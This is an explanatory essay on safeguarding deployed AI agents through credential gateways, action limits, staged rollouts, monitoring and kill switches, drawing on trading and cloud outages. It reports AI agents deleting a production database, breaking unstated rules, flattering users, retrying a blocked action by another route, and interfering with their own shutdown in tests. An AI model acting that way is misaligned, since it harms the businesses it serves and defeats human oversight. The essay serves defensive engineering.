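A safer design puts a gateway between the agent and outside services. The agent requests an action such as "add domain", and the gateway checks the request, adds the credential and sends the request to Railway. The gateway runs where the agent cannot read its files, so the agent gets the result but never sees the credential. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, Erik P proposes a gateway that issues a short-lived credential for each approved request. It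 would refuse to issue one if the model, tools or settings differed from the approved configuration, so it could also catch some partial rollouts.

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume at once. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab had described a function that could delete a volume either way. Railway has since added the delay to the API, and it had recovered PocketOS's data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

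### Actions without a common unit

PocketOS also illustrates a deeper objection to borrowing from trading: agents' actions lack a common unit. An action can also be within every limit and still be wrong. A $40 refund to the wrong customer would pass all five checks, as would a polite email that gives one customer's address to another.

The lack of a common unit is the easier problem, because a company can count each kind of action separately rather than keep a single total. It can set stricter limits on actions it cannot reverse. The limits below are examples for a small shop.

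| Action | What to count | Can the shop reverse it? | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund** | Dollars | Rarely, without the customer's help | $200 each and $5,000 an hour |
| **Change to customer records** | Records affected | Yes, if it keeps the old values | 50 per call and 500 a day |
| **Deletion of customer records** | Records affected | Only during a delay before permanent deletion | 10 per call, with a 48-hour delay |
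| **Email to customers** | Recipients | No | One per call and 200 a day |
| **Disclosure of personal data** | People whose data leaves the shop | No | Only to the person concerned, unless a member of staff approves |

In many databases, the gateway can count the affected records before it makes a change final. It starts a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole, and runs the agent's command inside it. The database then reports how many records the command affected, and the gateway keeps the change only if that number is within the limit. If an agent tries to delete one customer but omits the condition that identifies the customer, the command might affect 80,000 records, and the gateway would discard the change.

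The gateway should block commands that do not report a number of records, such as one that deletes a whole table, unless a person approves them. A small number can also be misleading. PocketOS lost only one volume, but that volume held its whole production database. Whether an action is reversible can depend on the route, as it did at Railway, so the team has to classify each call the agent can make.

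### Rehearsing a change on a copy

The second part of the objection, that a permitted action can be wrong in context, is harder to answer because a rule that checks only the fields of a call doesn't account for how the action will affect everything around it. One possible solution is to try the action on a copy first. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a test of this idea on Postgres, a widely used database. PostgresAI sells Postgres tools and consulting and was testing its own design, so it had an interest in a good result.

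The company gave AI models tasks on live test databases while other queries were running. Valid commands can do damage in these conditions. For example, a change to a table may have to wait for a slow report to finish, and new queries on that table then queue behind the change. Models acting alone caused harm 13 times. Even the more capable models needed a check. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, yet it broke an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five attempts at one task, and three of those attempts disrupted the live system.

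PostgresAI's design divides the work between two models and ordinary software. One model proposes a change, the software tries each step on a clone of the live database, and the second model reviews the results. Only the software can change the live database, and it applies only the steps that have passed. When PostgresAI replayed the models' earlier changes through this process, it blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the 378 others.

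These figures probably overstate how well the design works, because PostgresAI calculated them afterward, on the same cases it had used to develop the approach. Thirteen harmful changes are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent, a result of 12 out of 13 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 64%. The 378 other changes included some that PostgresAI had not classified as safe, so some of those approvals may have been mistakes.

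A clone can also differ from the live system in ways that hide a fault. Deleting a table with 128 rows takes milliseconds, but deleting one of 5.1 tebibytes (about 5.6 terabytes) can stall the standby server that keeps a second copy. Grok 4.7 removed indexes, which speed up searches, because they appeared unused on the main server, but a second server relied on them. The reviewing models also made mistakes. GLM 5.3 approved a dangerous change because it had run quickly on a small table, while Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything.

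Rehearsing an action on a copy is most useful for databases and configuration, because a good copy responds much as the original would. It is less useful for refunds, because a payment provider's test mode can show that a request works but not that the customer deserves the money. It is also less useful for emails, because the harm depends on who reads them, and a test cannot reproduce that.

### Human approval for a few kinds of action

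A human reviewer can use context that the software lacks, but has time to check only a few actions. If a staff member spends five minutes on each review, checking 1% of the shop's 600 daily refunds takes half an hour, while checking all of them would take 50 hours. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, recommends deciding in advance which kinds of action need confirmation, based on their consequences and how reversible they are.

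Too many requests make approval meaningless, as the ignored pop-up warnings at Citigroup showed. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the commentator meelod contrasts a careful expert with an exhausted employee who clicks "approve" because the queue is too long, and notes that people in fast markets exert much of their control by setting limits beforehand. *Computation Is Not Authority* argues that a person who approved 93% of permission prompts was not really authorising each action. The percentage alone does not prove this, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. A better test is to slip in some requests known to be bad and count how many the reviewer rejects.

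A monetary threshold should apply to running totals as well as to single transactions. Fortune (2026) describes protocols among financial technology firms that require human authentication for transactions over $1 million. A refund agent would never reach this figure with one payment, and an agent allowed to make larger payments could avoid the check by making two payments of $600,000.

The reviewer should see the exact call and the results of any count or rehearsal, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Approval should come through a channel the agent cannot use, cover only that call, and lapse if any field changes. Crane suggests several kinds of confirmation, including typing the volume's name and sending a text message. Typing the name might make a hurried person stop and think, but an agent can fill it in as easily as any other field. A text message is safer if the agent cannot read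 it.

This leaves mistakes too small for anyone to review. The gateway can prevent some of them with rules based on context, such as paying refunds only to the card used for the purchase and sending a customer's details only to that customer's own address. But it cannot check whether a kettle was really broken. If the agent wrongly refunds six of the shop's 600 customers a day, at $40 each, none of the limits would stop it, and the shop would lose about $88,000 a year. That is more than the $60,000 it could lose in the 15-minute runaway.

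## Releasing a change in stages and confirming what is running

If a new release makes a refund agent pay a few customers wrongly each day, the limits on the agent's actions will not stop the errors. The team can detect them by running the old and new versions side by side and comparing their results. A staged rollout allows this comparison while keeping most customers on the old version.

### Planned and accidental mixtures of versions

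In a staged rollout, the team knows which servers have the new version, measures them separately and has set a date for extending or withdrawing it. A rollout is partial when the team wrongly believes that all the servers are running the same version. Knight Capital installed its router code a few servers at a time and missed one, so its staged rollout became a partial one within a week.

Engineers call the first servers to receive a change the canary and the remaining servers the control. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a "partial and time-limited" deployment. The time limit matters because an unfinished stage leaves the change on only some of the servers.

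Accidental mixtures also happen at AI companies. On 12 and 13 January 2026, some of the servers running Claude Opus 4.5 had mismatched configurations, so the system that distributes requests overloaded part of the fleet. Users had errors and poor service for about two hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). A mismatch is much harder to spot when a server returns plausible but worse answers instead of errors.

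### From one build to a full release

For the shop's refund agent, a staged rollout could go like this:

1. The team puts the model's exact version, the prompts, the tool definitions, the harness code, the permissions and the limits into one bundle. It gives the bundle an identifier computed from the contents, so that changing a single character changes the identifier.
2. The team tests the whole bundle together. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recommends doing this on the same software images that will go live, with real agents, models and tools.
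3. The new version receives a small share of customers. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours.
4. The team compares the two versions over the same hours, using thresholds that it chose before the release.
5. If the new version passes, the team widens it in steps, perhaps to 25% and then to everyone, and compares again at each step.
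6. The team confirms that every server has the new version, and the harness records the identifier with every action.

The comparison has to measure each version's failures separately. Suppose the new version handles 5% of tasks and fails in 20% of them. The overall failure rate rises by one percentage point, which staff could mistake for an ordinary bad day. A separate chart for each version shows the fault at once. Google warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing this week with last week, because customers behave differently on different days. It also advises against testing two changes at once, since their effects can mix.

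An agent can do the wrong thing without producing an error message, so the team also needs to compare what the agents do. Qi and colleagues list abnormal patterns of tool calls among the signals that should trigger a rollback. For the shop, useful measures include refunds per hundred complaints, the average refund, the share of cases passed to staff, and the number of calls the gateway rejects.

An agent's task can take much longer than a web page request, which affects both how to switch between versions and how to compare them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic updated Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends out several others to search in parallel. Because an update could arrive while these agents were in the middle of a task, Anthropic kept both versions running and gradually moved traffic from the old one to the new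 one. A first stage should last at least as long as one complete task. For refunds it may need to last longer, because a customer who was paid too little might not notice until the card statement arrives.

The groups running the old and new versions are rarely fully separate. If the new version saves a bad note in shared memory, the old version may follow it, and both groups then get worse. Comparing them would show little difference, so the team should also check each version against a fixed standard.

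A team could test a new version without exposing customers to it by sending it copies of real requests and discarding its responses. This works well for single replies but less well for agents, because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last one. For example, once the test harness blocks a refund that the agent tries to issue, the agent's situation no longer matches the real one.

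Much of this procedure comes from ordinary software, and there is little research on how well it works for agents. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the literature on staged releases concerns system and engagement metrics, and that few researchers have formally studied how staged releases transfer to models whose inputs keep changing. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found only fragmented evidence that repairs lead to lasting improvement across releases. They give one working example, the bank Nubank, which versions its prompts, tests them offline and releases them in stages.

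### How many tasks a first stage needs

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that *n* tasks all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in 0.8% of tasks, running 373 tasks gives a 95% chance of seeing it.

The table applies this to a shop that receives 2,400 damage reports a day. It compares a first stage that handles 5% of the reports with one that uses one of the harness's eight copies.

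| Share of tasks with the fault | Tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 5% (120 a day) | Time on one copy in eight (300 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | About 3 hours | About 1 hour |
| 0.8% | 373 | 3.1 days | 1.2 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 days | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 days | 100 days |

At this shop, the suggested stage of 5–10% of tasks for 24 to 48 hours would cover 120 to 480 reports. That would give a 62% to 98% chance of seeing the 0.8% fault, but only an 11% to 38% chance of seeing a fault that affects one task in a thousand. Small companies therefore need to run stages for longer than large ones do, or include a larger share of tasks in each stage.

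The formula also holds only if someone recognises the fault. If staff notice only one faulty task in ten, a 0.8% fault behaves like a 0.08% fault, and the shop needs 3,744 tasks. Faults are even harder to recognise when the old version makes the same kind of mistake. If the old version wrongly refunds 2% of customers and the new one 2.8%, a single wrong refund doesn't show that the new version is worse. Detecting the difference would take about 5,700 tasks on each version, by a standard calculation (80% power at the 5% significance level).

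A small first stage reduces how often a fault occurs, but a single fault can still do as much damage as it would in a full release. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database with a single call, and it could have done that from a stage with one customer. The pre-action controls therefore have to be in place before the first stage begins.

### When the trigger arrives after the rollout

If the input that triggers a fault does not occur during the first stage, *p* is zero and no number of tasks in that stage will reveal the fault. This happened before Google Cloud's outage in June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report, which dates the new code to 29 May and the policy change that triggered its fault to 12 June. Google had released the code region by region, which Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes as staging land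 mines across regions. But the policy change spread worldwide within seconds.

A year earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had crashed its customers' Windows computers in much the same way. It released new versions of its sensor, the program that monitors each computer for attacks, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the files that defined what the sensor looked for went to all customers at once, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

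In the sensor version released in February 2024, one definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the sensor never tried to read the 21st field because every test, and every file sent out over the following months, accepted any value there. The program that validated new files also missed the mismatch because it assumed 21 inputs.

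At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that did require the 21st value. Sensors tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but that did not restart the computers that had already crashed. It took ten days to get about 99% of the sensors back online.

Releasing the file in stages would almost certainly have prevented most of these crashes. Affected computers crashed the next time Windows sent CrowdStrike's sensor a certain kind of notification, and a crash is easy to notice, so a first release to a few hundred machines would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now sends these files to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period after each.

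Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the same gap behind two outages in November and December 2025. The company released software to its employees first and then to a growing share of customers, with automatic rollback, but its configuration changes reached 90% of servers within seconds. It promised to release configuration changes in stages too.

For an agent, the trigger might be a new refund policy, a monthly job or a rush of complaints after a faulty batch. If the team controls the trigger, the team should release it in stages like any other change. Otherwise, the team can create the trigger on purpose during the first stage, for example by sending a test complaint dated after the new policy begins.

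### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

In the published cases from AI companies, models gave worse answers and wrote worse code. None involved sudden financial losses like Knight's, but they are the best available evidence on how well staged releases and testing find faults in a model's behaviour.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. This routing error caused a partial rollout that Anthropic had not intended.

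At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more ordinary requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) also reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. An unrelated change had increased the share of affected requests twentyfold at its peak, so a fault rate that looks tolerable in the first stage of a release may rise later.

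The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too. Tasks from the same user are therefore not independent. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of users and hits all of their tasks. If 37 users send ten tasks each, the team sees 370 tasks but has only about a 26% chance of including an affected user. The team should count users as well as tasks.

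Anthropic released changes to small groups first and ran benchmarks and safety evaluations. It concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Two other faults, introduced on 25 and 26 August, caused symptoms that differed across hardware and included Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

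Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its live systems. Running them there is the more important change, because a test server can't reveal that live requests are going to the wrong place. But counting the ordinary requests that reached the long-text servers would have revealed the routing fault more directly than evaluating answer quality. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the software engineer Mike Hearn makes a similar complaint about another of the three faults, saying he saw no sign of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) for it.

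### GPT-4o and a test that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The update caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

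OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update.

A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the trial measured approval and people tend to approve of an agreeable answer. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that pointed to the problem, and under OpenAI's process they could not stop the release. The shop could make the same mistake if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction, because customers seldom complain about a refund they did not deserve.

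The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, which left OpenAI little time to learn from one group of users before the release reached the next. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to quantify and the trial looks good.

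### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained of worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| In force | Change | What went wrong | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, because long thinking made the program appear frozen. | Users found the agent less intelligent. | Tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, and Anthropic accepted it in return for speed. |
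| 26 March to 10 April | The program cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had taken its earlier steps. | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of those that staff tested. |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of the agent's messages. | In a broader set of tests, one evaluation fell by 3%. | The tests that Anthropic ran before the release, over several weeks, showed no decline. |

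Each change reached a different group of users on a different date, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. Many of its staff used different builds of Claude Code from the public, so their daily use was a poor test of the public version. The 26 March bug also got past several human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

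Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. Changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence will also have a waiting period and a gradual rollout. These measures suit the second and third faults well. The first fault was a deliberate choice, so a gradual rollout would have helped only if Anthropic had asked the first users whether they wanted the tradeoff.

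Outsiders found signs of the decline by examining the agent's actions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had moved from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm every detail, but comparing tool calls between versions might have revealed such a shift earlier.

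The same article quotes a user who pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but that it can go unnoticed for several tasks in an automated process. A company whose agents work unattended can't rely on complaints as much as Anthropic did.

### Confirming the version on every server

At the end of a rollout, each server should compute the identifier from the code, prompts and settings it has loaded into memory, because a file on disk may be newer than the running program, and a deployment script may report success without having reached the server. A separate program then checks the reported identifiers against the list of servers that can receive tasks. If the shop has eight copies of the harness, it needs eight matching identifiers, and a copy that does not respond counts as a failure.

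Copies that fail the check should get no tasks. The check has to run again whenever a server starts, because a server restored from an old image can bring back the old version days after the release. Once every copy has passed, the team can retire the old version and its credentials.

Recording the identifier with each action makes later errors easier to trace. Qi and colleagues recommend that records include the versions of the model, the prompt, the policy and the code that connects the tools. If a customer reports a wrong refund, the shop can then find every other refund the same version issued and check whether the mistakes began with the release.

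Confirming what is running is hardest when an outside company hosts the model, because the customer cannot compute an identifier for it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its systems, but random variation could also explain a single failure, and only repeated runs on both days could distinguish the two explanations. Checking the model's name is not enough either, because in August 2025 some requests for Sonnet 4 were misrouted and answered by Sonnet 4 on the wrong servers.

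A team that depends on such a model can run a fixed set of tasks on it several times a day and look for changes in the results. It should also ask the provider to announce changes. After the Claude Code episode, one commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted Anthropic to at least tell users when the system prompt had changed. Another user reported that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. If Anthropic had published an identifier for each prompt, users could easily have checked whether the limits were gone.

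### Consistency against exposure

Keeping every server on the same version has advantages. During a staged rollout, two customers with the same broken kettle may get different answers, and staff who handle complaints must find out which version each customer used. Every extra version or platform also adds combinations to test. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, in comments quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth slower development and a worse experience for customers.

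But if the new version is faulty, releasing it everywhere at once puts the fault on every server, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. For an agent that can spend money or change data, limiting exposure should usually take priority over consistency. The shop can apologise for a few days of uneven treatment more easily than it can recover thousands of wrong payments. It can also keep each customer, and each unfinished task, on one version, which preserves the consistency that matters most.

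Running two versions at once is unsafe when they interpret the same data differently, as Knight's servers did with the reused flag. The team must either make the versions compatible before the release starts or prepare a complete second set of servers and switch all the traffic at once. The second method needs twice as many servers during the change and exposes every customer to the new version at the same time, so it is best kept for changes that cannot coexist with the old version.

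Urgent fixes are harder to judge. Cloudflare's December outage began with an attempt to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and CrowdStrike released fast updates to keep up with attackers. Even so, Cloudflare now considers near-instant worldwide changes rarely necessary, and a ten-minute first stage would catch a fault that crashes every machine it reaches. The clearest exception is a stolen or misused credential, which the team should revoke everywhere at once because the agent or an attacker can still use it on any server that accepts it.

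## Detecting a runaway system and stopping it

Limits and staged releases reduce the damage a fault can do, but some faults get past both, and the damage then depends on how long the system keeps running. At Knight, senior staff saw large positions as soon as the market opened, but the router kept trading while they looked for the cause. A firm needs a reliable count of its system's actions and a switch that can stop the system before anyone knows the cause.

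### A record the system does not keep itself

A program that miscounts its own actions cannot report the mistake. Power Peg's count no longer rose as it bought shares, so a monitor that relied on this count would not have shown a problem.

Trading firms can avoid this problem by receiving each execution report twice. The exchange sends one copy to the system that placed the order and another, called a drop copy, over a separate connection to a system that places no orders. The second system adds up the executions and compares the total with what customers ordered. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys 100 at a time, the eleventh execution brings the total to 1,100 and reveals the fault. A pre-trade control would do better, because it would reject the eleventh order. But the drop copy still reveals the fault if that control is missing or, as at Knight, comes before the faulty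 component.

In the EU, RTS 6 requires firms to check their own logs against what exchanges, brokers and clearing firms report about their orders and exposure. They must do this in real time when those reports arrive in real time.

For a refund agent, the payment provider's list of completed refunds can serve as the drop copy. A monitoring program should fetch the list with its own read-only key and store it where the agent cannot change it. The program then matches each refund to a request the gateway approved. A refund without an approved request means money is leaving by another route, perhaps through a forgotten key. If the amounts differ, one system may be working in pence and the other in pounds.

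This check will not catch refunds that the gateway approved but the customer did not deserve. To find those, the program has to compare refunds with something the agent does not control, such as the number of complaints. If refunds double while complaints stay level, someone should investigate the agent.

The monitor should also detect when an expected action does not happen. The New York Stock Exchange once failed to run the opening auctions for some securities, and it had no written procedure for checking that auctions had taken place. According to Markets Media, the exchange did not know the full scope of the problem until nearly 90 minutes after trading opened. The failure led to trading pauses in 84 securities and thousands of cancelled trades. Similarly, if a shop's agent stops paying refunds, there are no suspicious refunds to flag, so the shop needs an alert for too few refunds as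 well as too many.

Long tasks are harder to monitor. OpenAI wrote that when models work for hours or days, checking individual actions is no longer enough to follow where a whole run is heading. In one case, a control blocked a model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model tried again by a different method. Either attempt alone might look minor in a log. A monitor that groups rejected calls by task makes this persistence much easier to see.

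### Alerts that reach someone or stop the system

Knight's staff did not read the 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and at Citigroup the person covering for another desk did not escalate 284 alerts. These messages could have helped, but nobody at either firm was clearly responsible for acting on them. The PRA (2018) expects firms to keep an inventory of their risk controls that lists, for each control, who receives its alerts and when, who may change its settings, and whether it only notifies people or also restricts trading.

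RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm. Everbright's program created 26,082 orders in two seconds. An alert that met the standard could have arrived after the last of them, so faults this fast need an automatic block.

In slower systems, the length of the time window greatly affects how quickly an alert detects a fault. Suppose a shop's agent normally pays 90 refunds in its busiest hour, or about 15 in ten minutes. The shop could raise an alert at more than 120 refunds in an hour or more than 30 in ten minutes. If refunds arrive independently, each rule gives a false alarm about once in 900 busy hours. But if a fault makes the agent pay five refunds a minute, the hourly rule takes 24 minutes to trigger and the ten-minute rule takes just over six. Real refunds tend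 to come in bunches, for example after a faulty batch of kettles, so both rules would give false alarms more often than once in 900 busy hours.

An alert should go to one named person on duty, with a named deputy. It should give the metric's current value, its normal range and the way to stop the agent, so that the recipient doesn't have to search for instructions. If nobody acknowledges the alert within five minutes, the system can call the deputy. If the deputy doesn't respond within another five minutes, it can stop the agent automatically.

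### Noticing, deciding and taking effect

A runaway system keeps running until someone or something notices the fault, someone decides to stop the system, and the stop takes effect. Published timelines rarely give separate times for the last two steps, but they show where the delay was longest.

| Incident | From first harm to noticing | From noticing to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Knight Capital, 2012** | At most about 5 minutes | About 40 minutes |
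| **Citigroup, 2022** | About 11 minutes | About 3.5 minutes |
| **Grok, 2025** | Up to about 13 hours | At least 3 hours |

Better alerts would have helped Citigroup most, because the trader began cancelling soon after finding the mistake. Knight mainly needed a rule for when to disconnect the router. xAI needed both better alerts and a shutdown rule, although it may have kept Grok running partly because its staff were still looking for the cause.

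The same division can guide spending on controls. Suppose an agent wrongly pays out $4,000 a minute, and staff take ten minutes to notice, four to decide and one to carry out the stop. The total loss is $60,000. An alert that cuts the time to notice to one minute saves $36,000. A written rule that cuts the decision to one minute saves $12,000, and an instant switch saves only $4,000. An automatic halt removes most of the first two delays, but it stays effective only if people don't override it too readily.

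### Goldman Sachs lifts its own circuit breakers

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs had automatic halts that worked. Goldman traded options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. When a customer's order came in, an internal matching engine looked for one of Goldman's own indications of interest, called axes, to pair with it. The axes depended on price, size and other conditions. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that Goldman meant the axes to stay in the engine until they were matched.

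The day before, Goldman had switched to a new system for this matching. A configuration error in one of its order routers turned the axes into live orders and gave each a price of $1. The router sent about 16,000 of these orders to options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began, according to the SEC (2015). Goldman's price check allowed a much wider range before the opening than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime range would have stopped thousands of the orders.

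The second defence was a set of circuit breakers, which cut off outgoing order messages when their rate passed a threshold. An employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the firm's options trading, repeatedly lifted them after they triggered, both before the opening and during the first two minutes after it.

ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that the employee lifted the breakers without authorisation from the options traders, and that Goldman had not told Mission Control about the new system. Someone who did not know about the release had less reason to suspect that the burst of messages was a fault. The Star (2015) adds that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policy on the breakers and that the responsible staff did not fully understand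 it.

Goldman found the problem before the market opened. It stopped creating the orders and began cancelling those it had already sent, but did not finish in time. Within minutes of the opening, exchanges executed trades in about 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares.

Goldman could have lost $500 million. It lost about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. The two options markets run by NYSE Euronext cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts, according to a source in a Reuters report excerpted by Better Markets. Goldman's own controls were not what reduced the loss, and a company whose agent pays the wrong people can't count on having the payments reversed. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

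The SEC also found a fault that played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated its use of its capital limit only every 30 minutes, had no automatic block if it exceeded the limit, and for several months left some business units out of the calculation. A runaway system that started just after one calculation could have run for half an hour before the next one included its trades. The whole incident of 20 August might have spanned only one or two calculations.

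Goldman's case suggests two rules for automatic halts. First, the people who can lift a halt must know about every release. RTS 6 now partly covers this by requiring firms to tell traders, compliance staff and risk managers about changes to how a system functions. Second, they should lift a halt only if they can explain why the activity is legitimate. It isn't enough that no colleague objects, because colleagues may not know what is happening either.

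### What a kill function must do

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges, including orders from individual traders, desks and clients. To cancel only the right orders, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lets a firm use a combination of switches and procedures suited to its systems instead of a single kill button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A firm with five trading systems can therefore have five switches. But if five people have to operate them, the firm needs to know that all five are reachable, and the stop takes as long as the slowest person takes to act.

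A program that is still running can send new orders after a firm cancels its existing ones, so the firm must also stop it from trading. The PRA defines a kill switch more broadly than order cancellation, to include manual and automatic controls that stop trading or block a user's access. Firms must also decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders. If a firm blocks every message from a faulty system, it may block that system's cancellations too, so it needs another way to cancel, such as a separate connection to the exchange.

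### The case against an abrupt stop

In October 2013, soon after Knight's fine, the article *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported industry concerns that regulators' efforts to shut down rogue algorithms could backfire. A sudden stop can cause losses. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell index futures of the same value, so that a fall in the market costs it little. If someone stops the system between the two trades, the shares are unprotected, and a 2% fall costs the firm $200,000.

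Stopping a market maker can also hurt other traders, who buy and sell against its waiting orders. If it withdraws all its orders, the next seller may have to accept a much lower price, and if several market makers withdraw together, prices can drop sharply.

Firms usually stop a runaway system in stages. They first prevent new activity, then cancel pending orders, and decide separately what to do with existing positions. Selling everything at once would repeat part of the original damage by replacing uncontrolled buying with uncontrolled selling. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have other ways of managing the remaining orders and positions.

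The stages do not completely remove the problem. A pending order may be the second half of a hedge, so cancelling it can increase the firm's risk. The ability to cancel only some orders therefore matters. A firm could also let a person send orders that only reduce a position while all other orders stay blocked.

Even then, the firm has to compare the two risks, and in a true runaway, letting the system continue is usually much riskier than stopping it. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a four-second delay would have created as much unwanted exposure as the unfinished hedge in the example. The objection is stronger when a system shows only a slight anomaly, or when many firms would be stopped at once.

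McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that switching off AI could disrupt a company's daily operations and that companies need a plan for it. Stopping an agent may also leave a task half finished. For example, the agent may have refunded a customer but not yet cancelled the replacement kettle, so the customer receives both the money and the kettle. A half-finished database change can be much worse, which is another good reason to run such changes inside a transaction.

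### Stopping an agent

Many companies have not yet built a kill switch. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures.

Different alarms call for different responses. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for human approval, and a breaker for agents caught in a loop. A pause suits an agent that is doing something odd but not yet harmful, because it keeps the task intact while someone checks. A hard stop is better when money or data is already being lost, or when nobody can tell whether it is.

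Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests by Palisade Research, so the switch must not depend on the agent's cooperation. The following steps all happen outside the model:

1. **Block outgoing calls.** The gateway refuses every call from the agent. This should take about a second, and it prevents new actions through the normal route.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Staff cancel the agent's keys at the payment provider, the database and every other service, in case the agent has a route around the gateway. Some services accept a revoked key for a few more minutes, so the team should find out the delay beforehand.
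3. **Stop everything that can act for the agent or restart it.** This includes sub-agents, which have been given part of the task, as well as scheduled jobs, queued tasks and automatic retries. Staff should hold the queue, not delete it, because it also contains genuine complaints.
4. **Account for actions in flight.** Staff ask each outside service what happened to requests that it had received but not confirmed.
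5. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the prompts, notes, tool calls and version identifiers before they restart or delete anything.

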